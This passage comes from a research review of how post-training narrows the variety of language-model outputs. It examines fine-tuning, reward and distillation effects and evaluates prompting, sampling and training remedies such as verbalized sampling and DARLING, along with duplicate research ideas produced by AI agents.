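| OLMo 2 7B | −42% | −21% | not tested |
| OLMo 2 13B | −15% | −26% | not tested |

In three of the four models, supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss of diversity. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in another open training project, where fine-tuning reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35 and preference tuning then reduced it only to 2.17. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, however, cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference tuning reduced it.

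These results limit how much typicality bias can explain. Supervised fine-tuning involves no preference judgements, so a preference for familiar text can't directly cause the losses at that stage. A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model to match its examples. If nine in ten examples compare time to a river, a model that learns them perfectly will make that comparison nine times out of ten. Typicality bias could still contribute indirectly, because the models that wrote the examples had usually been preference-tuned.

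Karouzos and colleagues think the breadth of the examples matters most. After training on the wider set, the Instruct model regained a median of 40% of the diversity that the Think model had lost. This is close to an experiment on the data, but further training on any new examples might also have restored some variety. Both models ended up at similar levels, with 38% and 34% of the base model's diversity, so broader data seems to have changed when the loss occurred more than its final size.

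Six other versions of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, even though their training had no penalty for moving away from the base model. The theory that maximising reward leads to collapse describes where training would end up if it ran to completion, so this result need not contradict it. These versions may have stayed varied largely because training had changed them so little. On a set of school maths problems, they got 50% to 61% right on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the Think model.

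The training that reduced variety also improved the answers. On creative writing, variety, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the Think and Instruct models, but an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The versions that skipped the first two training stages kept nearly all of their variety and won only about half of these comparisons. The Think model's stories also used more varied wording than the base model's, but their meanings were more alike.

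On tasks with checkable answers, some of the variety that training removed came from wrong answers. When only correct answers are counted, 83% of the loss remains on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on one coding test. Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so the same calculation can't separate the bad ideas that training removed from the good ones.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the loss of variety. When they made the Think model skip its reasoning, its answers were generally no more varied and it made more mistakes. The narrowing therefore came from what the model had learned, not from the format of its output.

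### Why different models pick the same answer

Sharpening makes a model's most probable answers even more probable, so its effect on agreement between models depends on whether they start with the same most probable answers. For example, we can raise two models' base probabilities for the same four metaphors to the power 3. In one case, both models have the same base probabilities. In the other, the second model has them in reverse order, so its most probable metaphor is the candle.

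| Base favourites | Chance the models match, before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Same order | 30% | 49% |
| Opposite order | 20% | 6% |

Either way, tuning makes each model more repetitive, and two answers from the same model match 49% of the time. But the two models agree with each other more often only if they had similar favourite answers to begin with. Otherwise, tuning makes them agree less often. For many models to give similar answers, they must therefore also have similar base models, similar rewards or training on each other's answers.

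Samanta, Holtzman and West tested the first of these in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (June 2026). They gave 15 tasks, such as picking a random digit or rolling a die, to two open model families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3. For each task, they started the answer with each of 100 openings, from "Let's pick the number:" to "Beep boop! Computing... The answer is", and collected 2,000 valid answers per opening.

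The base models' most common numbers varied widely with the opening. After supervised fine-tuning, every version of a task produced nearly the same distribution of answers, which closely matched one the base model had already produced for one of the openings. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning then mostly made the most likely answers even more likely. The main exception was picking a number from 1 to 500, where these later stages did not concentrate the distribution further.

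Samanta and colleagues then searched the 100 distributions from one family's base model for the one closest to the other family's answers after fine-tuning. As the other family's training continued, probability kept gathering on the numbers that this distribution favoured. They conclude that the favourites may come more from the task and the training text than from a particular model.

This supports the idea of shared base favourites, but "predicted" overstates the result. The researchers chose the matching distribution from 100 candidates by comparing them with the fine-tuned answers, so some of the agreement was built in and a fairly close match was likely. The continued match during later training is more informative, because they did not select for it. A stronger test would choose the distribution before looking at the other family's fine-tuned model. The two families also aren't fully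 independent, since some of the same people worked on both and may have used similar tuning data.

The result may also not extend to metaphors. Samanta and colleagues tried one-word metaphors for time, but with their 100 openings they couldn't find a matching distribution in the base models. They could show only that the later stages concentrated probability on answers that were already common after fine-tuning.

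The evidence for similar reward signals is more indirect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, base models from three companies all leaned towards the answers that raters preferred, agreeing with the raters 52% to 62% of the time. If companies collect similar judgements, they will probably reward similar answers, but these agreement rates leave plenty of room for differences. Commercial developers rarely publish their reward models, so it isn't known how often two companies' reward models would choose the same answer from several good ones.

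### Learning from other models' answers

Training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, could make models alike even if their base models favoured different answers. If a teacher model nearly always compares time to a river, a student that copies it will too. Three students of the same teacher would then make the same comparison, even though none was trained on the others' answers.

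Jiang and colleagues suggest that training on text from other models makes different companies' models alike. Olmo 3 lends this some support, since developers trained it on examples from models by Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI. But Karouzos and colleagues' study doesn't test the suggestion, because it measured how varied each Olmo model's answers were, not how closely they resembled answers from the models that supplied the examples.

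Developers can also add AI-written text to training data unintentionally when they collect new material from the web. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated many rounds of training on generated data. When each round's output replaced the old data and a filter kept only samples close to a reference, the rarest group disappeared with 100 or 300 samples and almost disappeared with 500. Keeping the older data slowed the loss but didn't prevent it. The simulation used simple mathematical distributions, so it shows how filtering can eliminate rare ideas but not how quickly this would happen in a language model. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) note in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* that agents can also converge by reading each other's output, without further training.

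### What experiments have tested

Researchers have changed some of the proposed causes and observed the result, while they have inferred others from patterns in existing models.

| Proposed cause | What researchers changed | What they have not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow fine-tuning examples | The examples, along with the starting model | How much is due to the examples alone |
| Typical chatbot openings | A few words in a base model's answers | How much they matter in post-trained models |
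| Raters' taste for familiar text | Nothing; they measured the taste in existing ratings | That removing it would restore variety |
| Similar base favourites | Nothing; they compared existing models | That the favourites carry over to open-ended prompts |
| Similar reward signals | Nothing | That rewards make companies' models agree |
| Training on other models' text | Simulated data | That it makes companies' models agree |

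The experiments mostly concern repetition within one model, and the causes of agreement between models are still largely inferred. Researchers could test distillation directly by fine-tuning two unrelated open base models on examples from the same teacher, then repeating the experiment with a different teacher for each model. If shared teachers are an important cause, the two models should agree much more often when they share a teacher.

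## Getting more varied answers by prompting, sampling and training

Post-training concentrates a model's probability on a few answers, but many others usually remain possible. Users can try to get these other answers by changing the prompt or the sampling settings, and developers can change the training. A fair test of these methods has to measure quality as well as variety.

### Drawing less likely words

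A higher temperature makes the model's most likely answers come up less often, but it applies to every token, including those where only a few choices make sense. Suppose that at each step of a 100-token answer, tokens that would ruin the text have a combined probability of 0.1%. The answer then has a 90% chance of avoiding them all. If a higher temperature raises that probability to 2%, the chance falls to 13%.

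Raising the temperature also does little when a model very strongly favours one answer. The slides for *SimpleStrat*, a method for varying answers, describe a model that played "rock" in 99 of 100 games of rock paper scissors. If that was at a temperature of 1 and the other two moves were equally likely, the model would still play "rock" about 88% of the time at a temperature of 2.

Min-p sampling is meant to make high temperatures safer by tying the cutoff for unlikely tokens to the probability of the most likely one. With min-p set to 0.1, a token can be sampled only if it is at least a tenth as likely as the top token. The cutoff is 9% when the top token has a probability of 90%, but falls to 2% when the top token has a probability of 20%. The model can therefore sample from a wider range of tokens when it is less certain.

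Jiang and colleagues tried min-p at 0.1 with a temperature of 2. Similarities above 0.9 became less common, but 81% of pairs still exceeded 0.7 and 61.2% exceeded 0.8. In their main experiment, 79% of the averages had exceeded 0.8. If the two figures for 0.8 measure the same thing, which is uncertain, the new settings reduced the share above 0.8 by less than a quarter. The test also changed the temperature and top-p, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from min-p.

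### Whether training has to change

From this result, Jiang and colleagues concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". They added that min-p works less well on questions with one right answer, and that relying on sampling settings leaves users to work out which settings to use. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* had also found, in tests on book reviews and code, that changing the sampling or the prompt did not restore enough variety, and it traced the problem to alignment training.

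Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure is not evidence about other methods, such as changing the prompt. They also point out that Jiang and colleagues tested no change to training and so had no evidence that such a change would work better. They add that min-p may never have increased variety. In 2025, Schaeffer and two co-authors reanalysed human ratings that min-p's developers had collected and released. They found that the developers had omitted a third of the scores from their first evaluation. Neither that evaluation nor a second one showed min-p beating ordinary sampling on quality, diversity or the trade-off between them.

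The first two objections hold whether or not min-p works. The third fits less well with the Infinity-Chat results, where repetition fell somewhat, although the higher temperature could explain that. None of the three objections addresses the concern about leaving the work to users. Schaeffer and colleagues reply to that concern separately, saying that a company can put instructions in the system prompt (the standing text that a chatbot receives before the user's message) or rewrite requests automatically.

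### Varied wording or varied ideas

To show that a simple change can work, Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request "Write a metaphor about" a topic in five ways. One version added the word "creative", another asked for something original and memorable that avoided clichés, and a third suggested drawing on an unexpected domain. The fourth told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and the fifth told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. They chose all five before seeing any results. For each of 12 topics, they collected 50 answers from each of 15 models to the original request and to each rewording, for a total of 54,000 answers.

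All five rewordings increased the average spread of the embeddings, both within each model and across the pooled answers. The poet persona had the largest effect. It raised the pooled effective rank, which measures how many directions the answers spread in, from 43.7 to 120.2, and the average within a single model from 17.4 to 28.9. The poet persona's answers were about 26% shorter than the originals, so longer answers can't explain the increase.

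The average distance between answers changed much less than the effective rank. For the pooled answers, it rose about 30%, from 0.341 to 0.443, while the effective rank nearly tripled. Effective rank can rise a lot when a model describes the same river in more unusual language, so it is weak evidence of new ideas. The rewordings also did little to separate the models. The poet persona increased the angles between the models' average answers on only one of the twelve topics.

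The researchers also counted the ideas in answers to the plain request and two of the rewordings, applying the labelling method described earlier to two samples of 100 answers per topic.

| | Plain request | Poet persona | "Avoid the usual answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common idea, share of all answers | 39% | 18% | 20% |
| Most common idea, share of classified answers | 48% | 34% | 35% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.34 | 3.99 | 3.97 |

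The most common idea's share clearly fell, but the increase in the effective number of ideas was small enough to be chance (the lowest *p*-value was 0.39). Schaeffer and colleagues therefore claim that the embeddings became more varied and the most common idea less dominant, but not that the number of ideas increased. They also note that NoveltyBench, which counts distinct answers, found little benefit from a system prompt asking for novelty.

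However, the count would miss rare ideas, because it included only ideas that appeared in at least ten of the 100 answers. If a rewording replaced twenty river metaphors with twenty different metaphors that appeared once each, the count would include none of the new ones. The share of answers that fitted no included idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, but those answers could contain many new ideas or just text that was hard to classify. The researchers didn't test whether the reworded requests produced better or worse metaphors.

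### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed that raters' preference for familiar text causes mode collapse, also developed a prompting method to get around it. In this method, called verbalized sampling, the user asks a model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and a probability for each. In another version, the user asks only for answers with probabilities below 10%.

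The method relies on a collapsed model's tendency to give the most typical reply to any request. If asked for one joke, the model tends to give the most typical one, but the most typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes contains several. Even a model that returned the same five jokes every time would have an effective number of five instead of one.

Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities also recovers the frequencies a model learned in pretraining. They asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states and compared its stated probabilities, averaged over ten attempts, with how often each state appears in a large public collection of training text. The KL divergence was 0.12, where zero is a perfect match. When asked directly, the model kept naming California and Texas. This is a favourable example because there are only fifty answers and their frequencies in text are easy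 to count.

On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling raised embedding diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level for direct requests. People also rated pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

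A plain list brought more than 90% of the improvement for jokes, but for stories the probabilities accounted for nearly all of it. Each task had only ten topics, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

Verbalized sampling also recovered much of the variety that post-training had removed from one open model, Tulu 3 70B. On poems, the base model scored 45.4% for diversity. After preference tuning, direct requests scored 10.8% and verbalized sampling scored about 30%, roughly two thirds of the base model's level. This doesn't mean the method restored the original distribution, because a model writing a list of poems can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them, whereas the base model's samples are generated separately.

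Basic verbalized sampling and plain lists both reduced quality somewhat, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Larger models lost less quality and gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. More elaborate versions, in which the model reasoned first or added further batches over several turns, improved quality in the larger models. Verbalized sampling can be combined with a higher temperature or min-p for more variety.

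A separate test shows that the added variety can be useful. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition maths problems with each prompting method, then trained small models on the problems and on solutions from another model. The small models averaged 32.8% on three maths tests before this training. Their average fell to 30.6% after training on problems from direct requests, but rose to 34.3% with problems from plain lists and 36.1% with problems from verbalized sampling.

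Longer lists bring out the cost in quality. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, tested 18 open models with a measure that credits each distinct answer for its quality:

$$\text{diversity coverage}=\frac{\text{total quality of the distinct answers}}{\text{highest total possible with the same number of answers}}$$

With a budget of 50 answers on prompts from real chats, the best model scored 18.5% when each request asked for one answer, 19.7% for two and 23.8% when it listed as many as it could. But the answers got worse further down the list, and requests for one answer produced better answers on average. Asking for one answer therefore suits someone who needs one good motto, while a list suits someone who will read many and choose. Even lists may run out of new answers. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that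 methods designed to vary a small set of answers start repeating themselves in long searches.

### Giving each request a different starting point

Listing makes a model write its answers in sequence. To get many at once, a user can send separate requests, each with a different starting point. This can be just a random string, as in String Seed of Thought, one of the prompting methods that *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) reviews. SimpleStrat has the model divide the possible answers into groups, then asks for answers from particular groups. For example, one request for a US state might specify a coastal state and the next an inland state. SimpleStrat increased coverage of the correct answers by up to five times on a set of questions with many answers.

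*Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, May 2026) adapted this for open-ended tasks. The system first asks the model for five broad directions in one planning request. It then sends 150 separate requests, 30 for each direction, and none of them includes an earlier answer. The method is "anchorless" because it needs no example ideas to steer away from. The researchers also tested a one-sentence instruction to make the answer stand out from others that might be generated for the same task.

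They compared these with methods that write a first set of answers, show the model some of them and ask for something different. The tasks were short stories, advertising slogans and unusual uses for objects. The table gives the increase in average embedding distance over ordinary separate requests:

| Model | "Stand out" instruction alone | Five directions plus the instruction | Best method that showed earlier answers |
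|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Planned directions did at least as well as showing earlier answers, with much less computation. On GPT-5.4, they used 1.6 times as many tokens as ordinary requests, compared with 3.7 times for the best of the other methods. The instruction alone added about 10% to token use.

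Automatic quality scores also rose, though no human judged the results. Slogans scored higher for using phrases that other slogans didn't, so their quality score was partly another measure of variety. Without slogans, quality still improved with the directions and the instruction together, but no longer reliably with the directions alone.

Average distance also favours this method, because five unrelated directions with a single idea each would reach 80% of the highest possible average distance even if the model repeated each idea thirty times. The distance from each answer to its nearest neighbour is a better way to detect such repeats, and on that measure the methods that showed the model its earlier answers did best. Planning directions therefore broadens the range of answers with little effort, but it does less to prevent near-copies within each direction. Researchers have similarly assigned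 different directions to AI agents that do alignment research.

### Rewarding variety during training

Prompting doesn't change the model, so every user or company has to apply it again. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead changed the reward in reinforcement learning. In their method, DARLING, the model writes eight answers to each prompt. A small classifier identifies which answers mean the same thing, and a reward model scores their quality. The reward for an answer is its quality score multiplied by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning.

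Suppose a model writes four metaphors for time: two about a river, one about a thief and one that makes no sense. Each river metaphor differs from two of the other three, so its quality score is multiplied by two thirds. Training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest.

| Answer | Quality | Difference from average, quality only | DARLING reward | Difference from average, DARLING |
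|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.9 | +0.175 | 0.6 | +0.025 |
| River again | 0.9 | +0.175 | 0.6 | +0.025 |
| Thief | 0.8 | +0.075 | 0.8 | +0.225 |
| Nonsense | 0.3 | −0.425 | 0.3 | −0.275 |

Rewarding quality alone favors the river metaphors most, whereas DARLING favors the thief metaphor, even though its quality is slightly lower. The nonsense answer still becomes less likely, because being different can't make up for poor quality. If the quality and diversity scores were added, a bad but unusual answer could score highest, and the result would depend on the scale of each score.

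Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chats. They compared DARLING with GRPO, the standard method it builds on, which rewards only quality. NoveltyBench counts the distinct answers in ten tries. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o compares answers with those of a reference model, and another AI judge gives the writing score.

| Model | Distinct answers | Win rate | Creative writing score |
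|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| with GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| with DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before training | 2.95 | 44.6% | 737 |
| with GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% | 1261 |
| with DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% | 1531 |

The smaller model lost more than half of its distinct answers when it was trained on quality alone. Training with DARLING kept them and also produced better-rated answers. Li and colleagues think that rewarding variety makes the model explore more during training and find better answers. On competition maths, DARLING improved both the accuracy of single attempts and the chance that at least one of many attempts was right.

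A human reader would probably find DARLING's gain in distinct answers smaller than its NoveltyBench score suggests. The classifier in DARLING's reward learned from the same human labels as NoveltyBench's scoring classifier, so the training came close to optimising the benchmark score. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, someone shopping for a wallet asks for a single shop and says they don't need the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a long explanation. The researchers count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ, even though both name the same shop.

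Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that Jiang and colleagues hadn't shown that training could help. DARLING's results suggest that it can, though they don't show that training is the only remedy. A model trained to vary its answers might also do so when the user wants consistency, so *PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce varied answers on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* does something similar, using special tokens to specify which kind of answer the model should give.

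### Using several companies' models

Jiang and colleagues warned that asking several models may not give more varied answers if the models have similar training. The gain depends on how often the models favour the same answers. In the previous section's example, two answers from the same tuned model matched 49% of the time. If a second model favours the same answers, mixing answers from the two leaves the figure at 49%. If the second model ranks the answers in the opposite order, answers from different models match only 6% of the time, and the figure for the mixture falls to about 27%.

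Embedding distances give mixed results on how much using several models increases variety. In Schaeffer and colleagues' study, metaphors from fifteen different models were on average almost 80% further apart than metaphors from a single model, but few people would consult fifteen models. In Terwiesch and colleagues' study, product ideas from four companies' models were barely more varied than a long list from the best model alone.

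Liu and colleagues made a stricter comparison by keeping the total at 50 answers and crediting only distinct ones, according to their quality. On the prompts from real chats, the best single model scored 23.8%. Taking half the answers from each of the best two, both OLMo 2 models from the same developer, raised the score to 25.6%. On a smaller set of prompts written for NoveltyBench, combining a model from Alibaba with one from Meta scored 45.6%, slightly below the 47.0% for a single model. These results don't support the idea that variety comes from combining models from different companies, although two pairs are too few to settle it.

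Choosing a different model for each prompt has more potential. Always picking the best model for each prompt would give 33.0% coverage on the real-chat prompts. That figure is somewhat inflated because some of the highest scores will be due to luck, and finding the best model this way requires running all 18. Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict the best model from the prompt alone, and it reached 26.3%. Letting it choose two models raised this only to 26.7%.

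The program also took two to three times as long as the best single model, partly because it often chose larger models. It gained 2.5 percentage points, less than half the 5.3 points the best single model gained from listing its answers instead of giving one at a time.

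## Duplicate research ideas from single models and groups of agents

Models also repeat themselves when asked for research ideas, which is another open-ended task. Repetition is especially a problem for a system that generates thousands of ideas and keeps the best, because duplicates add nothing.

### Four thousand ideas per topic

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) counted how many of a model's research ideas were new, and later studies have copied their method. To compare an AI agent's ideas with those of expert researchers, they designed the agent to generate far more ideas than it needed and then pick the best. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, on seven topics including bias, coding, safety and maths.

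For each topic, the agent retrieved up to 120 papers and ranked them by how relevant and interesting they were. Each request for ideas then included six example ideas and the titles and abstracts of ten papers drawn at random from the top of the ranking. It also listed the titles of all the ideas so far, with an instruction not to repeat them. The agent generated 4,000 short ideas per topic this way.

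To find duplicates, Si and colleagues embedded each idea with a small embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and compared it with every earlier idea on the same topic. An idea counted as a duplicate if its similarity to any earlier one was above 0.8. That left only about 200 distinct ideas out of 4,000 (5%) from which to pick the best. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the running total of distinct ideas levelled off.

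### Why the curve flattens

Suppose a model gives idea *i* with probability *p*ᵢ each time, whatever it has said before. The chance that *n* answers all miss that idea is (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. Adding up the chances that each idea has appeared at least once gives the expected number of distinct ideas:

$$E[D_n]=\sum_i \left(1-(1-p_i)^n\right)$$

The formula used earlier for admissions essays is the special case in which all ideas are equally likely. With 200 equally likely ideas, each has a probability of 0.005, and the curve looks like this:

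| Ideas generated | Expected distinct ideas | Chance that the next idea is new |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 23 | 89% |
| 100 | 79 | 61% |
| 200 | 127 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 199 | 0.7% |
| 4,000 | 200 | almost 0% |

The first 200 requests find 127 ideas, and the last 3,000 find about one.

In practice, some ideas are more likely than others, which changes the shape of the curve. Suppose 200 common ideas share 90% of the probability and 2,000 rare ones share the other 10%. The expected number of distinct ideas is then about 295 after 1,000 requests and 562 after 4,000, and the last 1,000 requests still add about 84. A curve that levels off therefore shows that the ideas a model has not yet given have very little combined probability. Those ideas may still exist, and a different prompt could make them more likely.

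The formula assumes that answers are independent, but the agent's were not. The curve flattened even though the changing selection of papers and the list of earlier titles should both have delayed repetition. However, by the end the list would have held thousands of titles, which may have been more than a 2024 model could use well.

### How far the count depends on the method

Si and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.8 after reading pairs of ideas, but no single threshold suits every prompt. A higher threshold would count more ideas as distinct, so the curve would flatten later.

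Comparing each idea with all earlier ones, including discarded duplicates, also lowers the count. An idea can be discarded because it resembles one of those duplicates, even if it differs from every idea that was kept. But two versions of one idea in very different words could have a similarity below 0.8 and both count as new. The figure of 200 could therefore be too low or too high.

Diversity scores also depend on the embedding model. Chen and colleagues used two embedding models to score the same research proposals, which were generated by groups of AI agents. Switching from OpenAI's model to an open one called BGE-large lowered the Vendi scores by 22% to 32% but hardly changed the order of the five types of group. This suggests that comparisons made with one method are more reliable than any absolute number of ideas.

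The share of distinct ideas also depends on how many are requested. In *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku, a newer model, short profiles of 24 AI researchers and asked for one research direction for each. At the same threshold of 0.8, the 24 directions formed 22 distinct groups. This share is far higher than the earlier 5%, but the sample is too small to show whether the newer model has a larger stock of ideas. A model with only 200 equally likely ideas would be expected to give about 23 distinct ones in 24 tries.

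The threshold may also have missed some repetition. The only two groups with more than one member were both pairs of directions about measuring uncertainty in clinical image analysis, and a reader sorting by theme might have put all four together.

Stronger models don't necessarily produce more varied ideas. In a larger test with 95 researchers, Xu and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the average similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.663 to 0.689. Terwiesch and colleagues found that several later models produced more varied product ideas than the original GPT-4, but variety did not increase steadily with release date.

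### Why novelty scores miss a narrow set

Researchers usually judge AI-generated ideas one at a time. A novelty score measures how much an idea differs from existing work, not from other ideas in the same set. If an idea scores 7 out of 10 and the model proposes it 200 times, the average score is still 7.

Expert reviewers rated ideas from the agent that produced so many duplicates as significantly more novel than ideas written by experts. Si and colleagues had 49 experts write one idea each, and 79 experts reviewed these and the agent's ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers could not have noticed the repetition, because the researchers had removed duplicates beforehand and each reviewer saw only two to seven ideas.

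Rankings of models also don't measure how varied each model's proposals are. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had 105 computer scientists compare proposals from 14 models and several research agents. Each of the more than 6,000 comparisons showed two proposals from different systems for the same task. GPT-5.1 ranked first among all the systems and DeepSeek V3.2 ranked seventh. But in the tests on groups of agents, which a different team ran, GPT-5.1's proposals were only slightly more varied than those of the older DeepSeek-V3. Their Vendi scores were 2.87 and 2.76, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison is loose because the DeepSeek versions differ, but a model that clearly leads in quality may not clearly lead in variety.

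Many automated research systems report no novelty check, even on single ideas. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems that automate parts of research, and only 38% reported any method of checking novelty.

Detecting whether a set of ideas is narrow requires measuring the whole set. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) does this without a similarity threshold. It gives nine model settings the same literature that human researchers drew on, labels each idea by the kind of research move it uses, and compares the spread of the labels, measured as entropy, with that of 11,683 human ideas. Low entropy means that the ideas repeat the same few moves, even if each one looks novel.

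### Searching more widely

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Nova* that agents repeat themselves because they search the literature too narrowly and without direction. Their system, also called Nova, starts from one paper and generates 15 ideas. To vary them, it uses recent popular papers, along with prompts based on ten general methods of discovery, such as looking for anomalies in existing theories.

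Nova then runs three rounds of planning and searching. For each idea in a round, the model picks fields that could add something new, retrieves papers from them, writes ten new ideas and keeps three. The 15 ideas become 45, then 135, then 405. A clustering algorithm then sorts the 405 into 100 groups, and Nova expands the idea at the centre of each group into a proposal.

More than 80% of Nova's ideas were unique, measured with the same embedding model and threshold that gave 5% for the earlier agent. The two percentages aren't comparable, because Nova produced 100 ideas per starting paper and the earlier agent produced 4,000 per topic. As the table above shows, 100 ideas drawn at random with replacement from a stock of only 200 would be 79% distinct. Nova also takes one idea from the centre of each cluster, which makes the final set more varied regardless of any effect from planning.

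Tests with parts of the system removed are better evidence. Hu and colleagues counted ideas that were both unique and, according to a language model, absent from the ten most relevant papers. With neither planning nor retrieval, the count rose only from 30.6 to about 31.4 between the second and third rounds. Retrieval without planning gave more ideas, but the count again rose little, from 42.4 to 44.1. The full system produced 3.4 times as many as the baseline. New papers therefore seem to help most when the model looks beyond those closest to its current ideas. Even with the full system, though, further rounds brought no steady increase.

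### Choosing a varied set for many researchers

Nova is designed to widen one pool of ideas, but many researchers who each ask an AI system for a single idea can still all receive the same one. Xu and colleagues designed DivAlign to prevent this while still giving people ideas they can use. In their pilot test, research directions scored an average of 0.765 for how well they suited their intended recipients and 0.594 for how well they suited the other researchers, so simply swapping ideas between researchers would not work.

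DivAlign first builds a detailed profile of each researcher from a biography and up to 15 papers. A model then proposes five directions per researcher and scores each on whether the researcher could carry it out, could engage critically with the literature and would learn something from it. The average of these scores is the fit, *A*. Finally, the system chooses one direction for each researcher, always taking the remaining combination of researcher *r* and direction *d* with the highest value of

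$$A(r,d)-\lambda\max_{d'\in S}\cos(d,d')$$

Here *S* is the set of directions already chosen, and λ, set to 0.2, is the weight given to avoiding repetition. For example, a direction with a fit of 0.80 and a similarity of 0.70 to a direction that someone else has received has a value of 0.80 − 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.66. Another direction with a fit of 0.78 and a highest similarity of 0.50 has a value of 0.68, so DivAlign ranks it higher.

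Xu and colleagues tested the system on 95 researchers in five areas of AI:

| Method | Average similarity | Similarity to nearest neighbour | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction from a brief profile | 0.331 | 0.704 | 0.752 |
| Best-fitting of five directions | 0.303 | 0.663 | 0.774 |
| DivAlign | 0.294 | 0.608 | 0.773 |

The last step reduced close repeats with almost no loss of fit. Detailed profiles alone did not help, since nearest-neighbour similarity was 0.706 with a single direction requested from each detailed profile. The system needed several candidates per person and a way to compare them across people.

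Some of the improvement is expected, because DivAlign selects for low embedding similarity, which is also what the test measures. As a partial check, sixteen AI researchers compared sets of five directions and more often preferred DivAlign's for breadth, distinctness and quality. But the other sets came from brief profiles, so the researchers' preference doesn't show how much the selection step added. DivAlign also needs a central system that sees everyone's candidates, which researchers who use chatbots separately don't have.

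### Groups of agents

Another common way to seek variety is to have several agents discuss a problem. Chen and colleagues analysed more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 machine-learning topics to see whether this works. In most of their experiments, three DeepSeek-V3 agents discussed a topic for several rounds, and then one wrote a proposal. Fifty groups worked on each topic without seeing one another's discussions. The variety scores compare the groups' final proposals, so they measure whether different groups reach different ideas.

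Chen and colleagues first varied the size of the groups:

| Agents per group | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score of 50 proposals | 3.09 | 3.22 | 3.24 | 3.37 | 3.32 |
| Score divided by number of agents | 1.03 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

The paper describes the fall from 1.03 to 0.47 as a drop in efficiency, but most of it comes from dividing the variety score by seven agents instead of three. Every group writes one proposal whatever its size, so there are always 50 proposals to compare. If group size had no effect on variety, the score would stay at 3.09 and the ratio would still fall to 0.44. The score actually rose by about 7% between three and seven agents, with increases on 17 of the 20 topics, which is a small gain for the extra computation.

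### Leaders, experts and students

The same team then assigned roles to the agents. Some groups consisted of first-year PhD students, some had a leader who directed two collaborators, and some mixed senior, mid-career and junior researchers. Others combined an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher. In groups without distinct roles, every agent was a senior AI researcher. The middle column below pools all 20 topics, and the last averages the single-topic scores.

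| Type of group | Vendi score, topics pooled | Vendi score within a topic |
|---|---|---|
| PhD students | 8.08 | 2.76 |
| Leader and collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 | 2.53 |
| No distinct roles | 5.57 | 3.09 or 1.66 |
| AI, biology and medicine | 4.65 | 2.20 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that authority suppresses variety, and the transcripts offer some support for this. In about 61% of the sessions with a leader, collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on", and in fewer than 1% they opened by challenging an earlier speaker. Their contributions had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening remarks, compared with 0.44 to the first speaker's remarks in student groups.

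The scores fit that conclusion less well. Groups with a leader had the second-highest pooled score. It is unclear whether they were less varied on a single topic than groups without distinct roles, because the study has conflicting single-topic figures for groups without distinct roles. A test of temperature settings gives 3.09, while a comparison with groups of different models implies 1.66.

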